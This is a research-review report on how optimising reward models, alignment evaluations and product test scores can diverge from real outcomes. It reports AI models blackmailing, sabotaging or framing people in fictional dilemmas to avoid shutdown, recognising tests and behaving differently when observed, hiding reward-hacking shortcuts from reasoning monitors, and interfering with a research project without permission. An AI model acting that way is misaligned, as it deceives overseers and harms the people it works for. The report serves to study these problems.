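*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. Under these conditions, a developer who sees true reward begin to fall can stop increasing n without missing a later recovery. A recovery may be possible when the conditions don't hold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated one case in which the goal seems to rise, fall and rise again, though they are unsure how reliable the calculation is.

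### Why rare, large errors matter

Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned score does not explain why the gold score falls. Such noise causes only regressional Goodhart, where quality still rises, but by less than the learned score. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something else was going wrong.

The tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, matters a great deal. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are two reward models. The first makes a small error on every answer, normally distributed with variance 0.25. The second gives 999 answers in 1,000 a score equal to their quality, but gives the remaining one a random score between 12 and 20, whatever its quality. The correlation between score and quality is about 0.89 for both models.

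| Answers to choose from | Quality of the chosen answer, small errors everywhere | Quality of the chosen answer, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

With 10 or 100 answers, the second reward model does slightly better. With 10,000, at least one answer almost certainly triggers the fault and gets the highest score, though it is no better than an answer picked at random. A correlation measured on ordinary answers would not reveal this difference between the two reward models. To find it, a developer would need people to check the highest-scoring answers.

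El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for an error that is independent of the goal. If the goal is bounded and large errors follow a power law, so that they become rarer only slowly as they get larger, increasingly strict selection on the measure first raises the goal and then returns it to where it started. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that, at a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting less than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1 percent needs a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, however, the very highest scores are an excellent guide to the goal.

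Errors are rarely independent of quality in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of the goal, the same slope as in the worked example at the start of this report. If the error tends to be larger for better options, with c = 0.3, the figure drops to 0.70. At c = −0.2 it is 0.94. In every case the correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero while the goal keeps rising, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign" Goodhart.

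They also give a harmful case, in which large errors are common and fall mostly on the worst options. The goal is never below 0 and averages 1 over all options. With a typical choice of constants, options scoring above 20 have an average goal of about 0.0025, so selecting them is far worse than picking at random.

A feedback loop can produce errors like this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms and rated each with a measure that underestimated how addicted users would become to what they had already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while the best algorithm available scored 56,539 on the goal. They present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about any real platform.

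### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better language model

Reward models have their own benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the chosen answer higher. This accuracy is the score, and the target outcome is the quality of the language model that a developer trains with the reward model.

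Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured that outcome with human votes. They had one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each ranked the answers. For each reward model's ranking, Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a copy of the language model to favour the top answer over a lower-ranked one. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models without knowing which is which, then cast 12,190 votes.

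The nine trained models got ratings from 1,172 to 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the untrained original. Four scored below the original, though by less than the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated language model.

Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results. Frick and colleagues had picked models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range, which weakens any correlation. Accuracy on their own set of human preferences predicted the results better, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and they had compared many measures before choosing the best predictors.

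Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write three answers, with true qualities of 1, 2 and 3. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks them correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. At the start of training, quality rises 50 times as fast with B. With enough training, however, the language model ends up writing the answer of quality 3 if trained with A, but only the answer of quality 2 if trained with B.

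*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The time needed to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers the language model is likely to write. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying all its scores by a constant does not solve this if the large gaps are between answers the language model almost never writes.

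They then trained a small language model with six reward models, using another reward model as the true standard. One of the six ranked every pair correctly but gave nearly equal scores. The table shows how well different properties of the six predicted the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true improvement |
|---|---|
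| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy does harm. They depend partly on the perfectly accurate reward model, which Razin and colleagues designed to produce slow improvement in training. Razin and colleagues also warn that the sign can change with a different set of reward models. Over longer training, less accurate reward models stopped raising the true score sooner, and the score sometimes fell. For best-of-n selection, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the outputs, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

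Malik and colleagues compared the two uses. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer among four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on those seven tests was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model called Tulu, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

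| Reward models | Benchmark score | Result of best-of-16 selection | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched Tulu and its training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Five built on another model or trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 72.9 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |
| Three spoiled with reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

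Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the result of reinforcement learning, but without the three spoiled models the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can distinguish very bad reward models from good ones, but it could not rank the good ones. Among the nine matched models, benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points, with almost no difference in the result of reinforcement learning. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, yet training with it raised Tulu's average by only 0.4 points.

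The negative correlation comes mainly from the mismatched reward models, which had high benchmark scores but were poorly suited to Tulu. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than download the model itself. They report the best point reached in each training run, so their figures leave out any decline from over-optimisation.

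Many newer reward models are language models that write out their verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But when both kinds of judge were used to train language models to write stories, the models trained with answer-only judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons.

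The gold judge was itself an answer-only model, which may have favoured judges of its own kind, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Larger answer-only judges did produce models that wrote better, even when the judge was bigger than the model it was training.

Raychev and colleagues also tested the effect of making a single judge more accurate. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0 to 83.2 percent. The writer trained with this improved judge peaked at 803 rating points, higher than the peak of the writer trained with the original judge, but it fell to 501 by step 460, when the other writer stood at 542. Which judge produced the better writer therefore depended on when the writer's training stopped.

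## Training a model against an alignment evaluation

Developers also train models to do better on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The score is often a rate of misconduct, so lower is better. The target outcome is the model's conduct in use, including in situations nobody thought to test.

Anthropic has published the most detailed case. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) lowered the same misconduct rate in several ways, then ran some of the resulting models through a broader assessment not used in their training. This second assessment served the same purpose as audit tests in schools.

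### The blackmail test and the wider assessment

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail him in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work.

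Kutasov and colleagues mostly used the average over three of these dilemmas, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time. Its pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text, ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so they could not have been in that text.

They blame a gap in the safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on its pretraining and continues the prompt as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. As some support for this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage dilemma when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

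The broader assessment is automated and covers many more kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's auditing tool Petri runs this sort of test. One model takes the model under test through a simulated situation lasting many turns, then another reads the transcript and classifies what happened.

### Similar dilemmas and advice to users

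The table gives the average misconduct rate on the three dilemmas after different kinds of further training. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
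| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

For the first method, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas closely resembling those in the test. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted. Training on these examples of the right conduct lowered the rate by only 7 points.

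Kutasov and colleagues then improved the responses by instructing the model, as it wrote them, to oppose deception, say openly when it was unsure and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way unprompted. The new responses had longer explanations of why the tempting action was wrong, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. Cutting some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each gave similar results, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

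In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. One user, a security engineer for a power grid, wants automatic defences to act more often without human approval. The model declines to choose a threshold, asks what went wrong in an earlier automated shutdown and suggests faster ways of getting approval. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations produced as good a test score as training on 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas.

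The reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more than the kind of situation. In the last step of preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, training on advice left the misconduct rate at 19 percent, barely below where it started, so being different from the test was not enough to make the advice effective.

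The broader assessment distinguished between two methods that the original test could not tell apart. Training on similar dilemmas had nearly eliminated misconduct on the three dilemmas but did not reduce it in the broader assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall result.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on copies of Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

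### Why unlike training data is better evidence

A model's score on a test of three dilemmas can improve greatly while its general conduct hardly changes. Suppose a model misbehaves 20 percent of the time in each of fifty kinds of situation, and the test covers three of them. If training on close copies of the test dilemmas lowers the rate to 1 percent in those three and doesn't change the other forty-seven, the average over all fifty falls only to 18.9 percent.

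Improvement on a test is harder to explain as a narrow habit when the training data is unlike the test. Suppose a developer thinks a new dataset is equally likely to change the model's conduct in general or to teach it a narrow habit, tied to situations like those in the dataset. If the dataset resembles the test, either change would lower the misconduct rate, so a lower rate leaves the odds about even. If the dataset is unlike the test, a general change might lower the rate 80 percent of the time and a narrow habit only 10 percent of the time. A fall in the rate would then raise the probability of a general change from 50 percent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 percent.

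This argument applies to the advice dataset only to the extent that the dataset differed from the test. Its conversations had a different format, and the model had nothing of its own at stake in them. But Kutasov and colleagues began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. Many of the users in the resulting conversations could get what they wanted by breaking rules or escaping oversight, much as the model could in the test. If a narrow habit learned from such material had a 40 percent chance of lowering the test rate, instead of 10 percent, the 89 percent would drop to 67. The good result on the broader assessment is therefore important, because that assessment covers misconduct on other themes.

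In a smaller experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the setting of the training tasks. They kept the users' ordinary harmful requests but added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need and made the accompanying instructions more varied. No task called for the model to act alone. Results on the dilemmas improved somewhat faster than with the plain requests. Because the training still contained nothing resembling blackmail, this too suggests that the model learned to apply its existing safety training more widely.

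### Stories and documents about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic also tried training on documents instead of conversations. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts discussing Claude's constitution. Others were fiction about AIs that behave well, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations and none written to resemble the test. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These figures come from a different starting model and from the blackmail dilemma alone, so they aren't comparable with the 22 percent in the table.

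The benefit lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on the documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmless behavior. The versions that behaved better before the reinforcement learning still behaved better afterward.

OpenAI had tested a similar idea in March 2026 and got much weaker results. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three runs with a model the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. During this stage, one model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another trained on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one. The third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning,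 with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the training data, the model trained on documents about good AIs scored highest and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored lowest, as expected. In more realistic conversations, those two models scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the model trained on the documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on the documents about good AIs. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

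The run with bad examples was a valuable control. Reading about good AIs improved conduct in conversation, and without that control OpenAI could easily have credited the good examples. Bad examples did about as well, so the gain probably came from something the two sets shared, perhaps just more discussion of AI safety. Anthropic's experiments with documents had no such control. But OpenAI trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

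The two companies' results do not directly conflict. OpenAI's documents were scenarios in which an AI makes a choice, while Anthropic's explained a set of principles. Anthropic also followed the documents with training on good conduct, which OpenAI deliberately left out. Even in OpenAI's experiment, the model trained on documents about good AIs did better on a blackmail test than the one trained on documents about bad AIs.

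In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on example conversations that followed those principles. Misconduct in dilemmas like Anthropic's fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Training on the documents alone or the conversations alone had a much smaller effect. But Li and colleagues wrote the principles specifically to discourage self-preservation, which the dilemmas test, so these drops are weaker evidence of a general change than they seem.

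Another of their experiments shows why good results on the training task are weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. They trained two copies of a model on the same conversations to prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American values. A test about cheese would probably not have distinguished the two copies, but the first went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

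### Recognising the test

A misconduct rate can also fall because a model gets better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better only when it detects a test will improve its score without improving its conduct in use. It can recognise a test it has never seen before from clues such as an implausible email or an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool.

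By mid-2025, models were already good at telling tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a study in which nine models sorted 1,000 transcripts into the two categories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks were graded or supervised as their capabilities training went on, so the skill doesn't come only from safety training.

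OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the suspicion that they were being tested. Covert rule-breaking increased when the suspicion was removed and decreased when it was added, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Safety training had also made the models mention tests more often, so some of the improvement that followed may have been a reaction to being tested.

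The same doubt applies to Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record on blackmail. In July 2026 Anthropic looked inside the model during the dilemma and found concepts such as "fake" active before it began to answer. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that the model sometimes resorted to blackmail when the researchers suppressed these concepts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that, as he understood it, this model's awareness of tests came mostly from its alignment training. If he is right, training on artificial dilemmas may have taught the model to recognize them. However, suppressing concepts inside a model can disrupt much else, so the experiment does not show how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real person.

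Anthropic's newer training methods have not removed the problem. Claude Opus 4.6, which was trained with them, refused to blackmail and gave ethical reasons without mentioning a test. However, The Decoder reports that a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context". The refusal could still be sincere, since a model can recognise a test and also have good reasons for what it does.

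Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. OpenAI compared six models' results on a test called "Respect warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations during real use of its coding tool, Codex. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The difference seems to depend on how the models interpreted the test. The overall success rate was 46.1 percent. It was 61.3 percent in attempts where the model's reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, and 22.8 percent where the model supposed that it should resist malicious instructions hidden in the task.

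A developer might therefore raise this score by up to 15 points by teaching models to guess the purpose of the test, with no benefit to Codex users. This assumes the wrong guesses caused the failures, but the cases with right and wrong guesses may have differed in other ways. The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored higher on it tended to do better in real use. The score can predict how models behave in real use even if raising it this way would not improve that behavior.

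Making tests more realistic helps for a while, but OpenAI warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anthropic now bases some of its tests on real internal transcripts. It still thinks models may recognise tests more often than its measurements show, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

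Training against a visible sign of misconduct can also hide the misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced open discussion of shortcuts by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

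### How long an assessment stays held out

Anthropic's broader assessment is a better guide than three dilemmas, but it still measures conduct in use only indirectly. It covers a limited set of faults in simulated situations, and models do the grading. Claude also wrote and revised much of the training material. If the grading model favors the same kinds of answers as the model that wrote the examples, it may give higher scores for a thoughtful tone as well as for good conduct. Comparing its grades with those of people who don't know how each model was trained would help check this.

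An evaluation also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose a training method. Suppose a laboratory tries twenty equally good datasets, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest-scoring dataset will look about 3.7 points better than it is. Rerunning the evaluation would reveal that error, but not a consistent bias in the grader, such as a preference for long ethical explanations. Each round of selection would favour datasets that benefit from that bias.

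Something like this may already apply to the three dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call them held out when the training data is unlike them, but they also used them to compare many versions of their datasets and regard such repeated comparison as one of the most important parts of their work. The dilemmas therefore influenced the choice between methods, although they stayed out of the training data. The older version of the broader assessment seems to have influenced those choices less. However, Anthropic recommends revising a method until it does well on a held-out evaluation, which will gradually make any fixed evaluation less useful as a held-out test.

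In 2026, Lynch and colleagues checked models from across the industry in new situations and found several other kinds of serious misconduct. Some recent Claude models, which no longer blackmail anyone in the original test, interfered with a research project without permission, although they told the team what they had done. Because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted scenarios to provoke particular models, the results are weak evidence of how common such conduct is. But the results do show that a model can get a perfect result on the blackmail test and still have other faults.

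### When training on the test is sensible

Kutasov and colleagues accept some training on the behaviour a test measures. For a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, they think it makes sense to train directly on the prompts that cause trouble. The goal is then to resist that jailbreak, and attackers will send much the same prompts as the test contains. A developer can keep some versions of the jailbreak out of training to check that the fix works on new wording, and can also test whether the model has started refusing harmless requests.

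On one view, blackmail is a symptom of a much broader failure. Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test removes the misconduct that the test can detect, so the developer may be left with most of the original problem and a test that no longer finds it. Only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were trained on such dilemmas.

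## Shipping product changes on test scores alone

A company with an AI product may change its instructions, its search tools or the model behind it many times a year. To measure how a change affects users, the company can run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users who keep the old one. It can also run both versions on a fixed set of tasks and have an AI judge score the answers. If it does both for many changes, it can check whether larger gains in the score brought larger gains for users. This relationship is the trial-level association, which nobody had measured for extra heartbeats before CAST.

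If the association is strong enough, a company might skip some A/B tests. Experiments are slow, and at Spotify only about 12 percent end in a shipped improvement, although about 64 percent teach Spotify something, according to its post *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*. The post recommends using scores to decide which changes deserve an experiment. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), also from Spotify, works out what a company would need to know before it could launch a change without one.

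### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call a test valid.

| Level | What the evidence compares | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single answers | The AI judge agrees with human markers |
| Cross-system | Different models | The benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | The change affects a user's outcome only through that user's score |
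| Trial | Changes to the product | Changes that raise the score more also help users more |

Developers usually check whether the judge agrees with people or whether the benchmark ranks models sensibly, and neither check involves changing a product. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge that a video service trained to agree with people about the quality of short explanations for its recommendations. The service's researchers considered agreement necessary but not sufficient, so they also ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2 percent more unfamiliar titles and had 0.3 percent more sessions in which they found something to play. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test shows that explanations help slightly but doesn't show whether higher-scoring ones help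 more.

The unit-level condition is Prentice's criterion from the heart-drug research. Schultzberg proves that this criterion can hold in every experiment while the trial-level association is zero. Suppose a company makes four changes, each affecting users only through their scores.

| Change | Effect on score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
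| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each experiment, the score accounts for the whole effect on the outcome. But half of the changes that raise the score by 1 point do harm, and so do half of those that raise it by 2, so the size of the gain doesn't help in deciding what to launch.

Conversely, Prentice's criterion can fail in every experiment even when a change's effect on the average score perfectly predicts its effect on the average outcome. Suppose every change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but each user's score contains a lot of random error. Among users with the same score, those on the better version will still tend to have better outcomes, because the score is only a rough measure of what the change did for them.

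For most AI products, nobody can check the test score against the criterion, which is the outcome for users. The score comes from a standard set of tasks, so no user has both a score and an outcome.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Schultzberg's main example is an invented customer-support agent. Its score is the share of sample replies that a judge marks as resolving the customer's problem correctly and within company policy. The outcome is the share of real customers whose problem is solved without human help and who don't come back within seven days. The company has records of 200 past changes.

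In the example, the changes' true effects on the score explain 60 percent of the variation in their true effects on customers (R² = 0.6). The company has only estimates of both effects, with typical standard errors of 1 percentage point for the score and 0.3 points for the outcome.

| | True effects | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of effects on the score | 4 | 4 + 1² = 5 |
| Variance of effects on the outcome | 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.3² = 0.18 |
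| Covariance | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| R² | 0.60 | 0.24 |

R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Noise inflates both variances but doesn't change the covariance, as long as the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Only 80 percent of the measured variance in score effects and 50 percent of the measured variance in outcome effects reflects real differences, so the company sees an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 instead of the true 0.6. It might abandon a useful score because its experiments were small.

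Each experiment has its own standard error, so the company can correct for the noise by subtracting the average error variance from each measured variance and recalculating R². Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low and the corrected one was 0.03 too high, though individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

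The correction can also make a weak score look excellent. If the company has the judge mark the same conversations that supply the A/B test's outcome, a lucky batch of customers will raise both the score and the outcome. When the errors in the two had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² averaged 0.98, though the true value was 0.60. Many companies run an A/B test only after a change has passed some informal check, so their records contain a narrow range of score effects. Subtracting the usual noise can then remove more variance than the records contain, and in one of Schultzberg's examples the standard fix produced an R² of 1. A company that knows what the old check was can adjust for it.

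### When to ship, test or stop

Suppose the support company will accept a 10 percent risk that a change it launches without an A/B test does nothing for customers or harms them. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution. If x is the measured change in the score, the expected effect on the outcome is then

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093 · (x − 0.5)

Here 0.05 and 0.5 are the average effects of past changes on the outcome and the score, in percentage points. The slope, 0.093, is the covariance (0.465) divided by the measured variance of the score effects (5). Actual effects vary around m(x) with a standard deviation of 0.216, so the risk is Φ(−m(x)/0.216), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

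| Measured change in score | Expected effect on outcome | Risk of no benefit or harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.00 | −0.37 | 96% | Stop |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +2.00 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship |
| +4.00 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The company launches a change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points, a cutoff Schultzberg calls the surrogate threshold effect. It drops a change that lowers the score by at least 3.02 points, because such a change has at most a 10 percent chance of helping. It runs an A/B test on every change in between. In this example, the company launches 14 percent of changes and drops 6 percent on the score alone, then tests the other 80 percent. About 5 percent of the launched changes fail to help, which is below the permitted 10 percent because most of them raise the score by well over 2.94 points.

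The gain required is larger when the score is less reliable. The threshold would be 4.84 points if the true R² were 0.3, and 1.85 points if it were 0.9. Halving the noise in the score, for instance by using more tasks, lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

A company has to estimate all these quantities from its own records, so the number of past experiments matters. Schultzberg simulated companies that aimed for a 5 percent risk. With 100 past changes, 20 percent of the companies ended up with a rule that exceeded the target, and with 400 changes, 6 percent did. The average company was well within the target in both cases, but a company has only one set of records and can't tell whether its own rule exceeds the target.

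The normal distribution is also a strong assumption. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group in which the score was weakly linked to the outcome. The company estimated the overall R² almost exactly, but 26 percent of the changes it launched failed to help customers, well above the promised maximum of 10 percent.

### A judge that treats the two versions differently

Adding tasks reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the support agent really improves, from 63 percent correct replies to 65 percent. The judge passes 90 percent of correct replies and mistakenly passes 5 percent of incorrect ones.

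| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are correct | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 |
| Passed by a judge equally accurate on both | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 |
| Passed by a judge that recognises only 87% of the new version's correct replies | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |

A judge with the same error rates for both versions shrinks the measured improvement by 15 percent. If it does this for every change, R² stays the same and the company can rescale its threshold. But if the judge misses slightly more of the new version's correct replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points.

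The size of the bias may also depend on the kind of change. A new model may write in a style the judge marks down, whereas a small edit to the instructions may not have this effect. Schultzberg mentions the known tendency of language models to favour their own writing as one way this can happen.

The remedy is to have people mark a sample of replies from both versions, then calculate the judge's error rates separately for each version. If the company knows only that those rates differ by at most 3 points between versions, a measured change of −0.25 could reflect a true change anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

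### Pooling unlike changes

If a company with few experiments analyzes them all together, it can find a relationship between changes in the score and changes in the outcome that doesn't exist within any one type of product change. Suppose half of its past changes were rewritten instructions and half were new models. On average, the rewritten instructions lowered both the score and the outcome by 3 units, and the new models raised both by 3. Within each group, both effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other. In the pooled records, each variance is 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so R² is 81/100, or 0.81. That relationship comes entirely from the difference between the groups, so the score can't help the company choose between two new models or between two sets of instructions.

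Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme case in which R² was 0.72 for edits to instructions and 0.02 for new models. Pooling the two groups gave an R² of 0.27, which described neither. With the pooled rule and a 5 percent target, the company would launch 9.8 percent of new models without an experiment, and 10.6 percent of those would fail to help. With a rule fitted to new models alone, the threshold would be 13.5 points and every new model would go to an A/B test.

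Schultzberg regards benchmark studies that compare very different models as the extreme case of pooling, since product teams mostly make small changes.

Even a carefully defined group of past changes provides evidence only about changes of that kind. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that nobody can prove in advance that a stand-in for users will work for an untried treatment. Past experiments offer the least support for using a stand-in to test a radical redesign, although that is where it would be most useful.

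### Random audits after launch

Once the company starts launching changes on the score alone, it stops measuring how those changes affect customers. It still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but those results may look normal even when high scores no longer predict a benefit to customers. For example, developers could learn what the judge scores highly and produce large score gains that don't help anybody.

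Schultzberg simulated this with 150 candidate changes in each period. From the seventh period on, raising the true score by more than 2 points reduced the benefit to customers. The simulated company kept launching about 19 changes a period without testing them, and 31 percent of these failed to help or did harm, about three times the promised maximum. A statistical check on the A/B tests it was still running detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations.

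The solution is to run an A/B test on a random sample of the changes that the rule would launch untested. In simulations where the company audited 40 percent of these changes, it detected the problem 96 percent of the time, typically three or four periods after the problem began. The audits have to be random, since a company that checked only suspicious launches would learn nothing about the rest. They need not delay launches, because the company can launch a change and keep a small group of users on the old version for comparison.

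### Headlines that were clear but unclicked

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes in public data from Upworthy, a media site that had tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. An AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

Noise in the measurements of both effects would have reduced the true R² by only about a third. After correction, R² was 0.023. At a 10 percent risk, the gain required for launch was 134 points, but the largest possible gain is 100. No headline change qualified, so all 183 would have gone to an A/B test.

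The judge's ratings and the readers' clicks probably measured different things. The judge's instructions favoured headlines that didn't withhold the point to force a click, and withholding the point may well attract clicks. A judge instructed to predict clicks might have done much better, so the result is weak evidence against test scores in general. It also doesn't show that the clearer headlines were worse, since a publisher that cared about informing its readers could reasonably prefer the judge's rating to the click rate.

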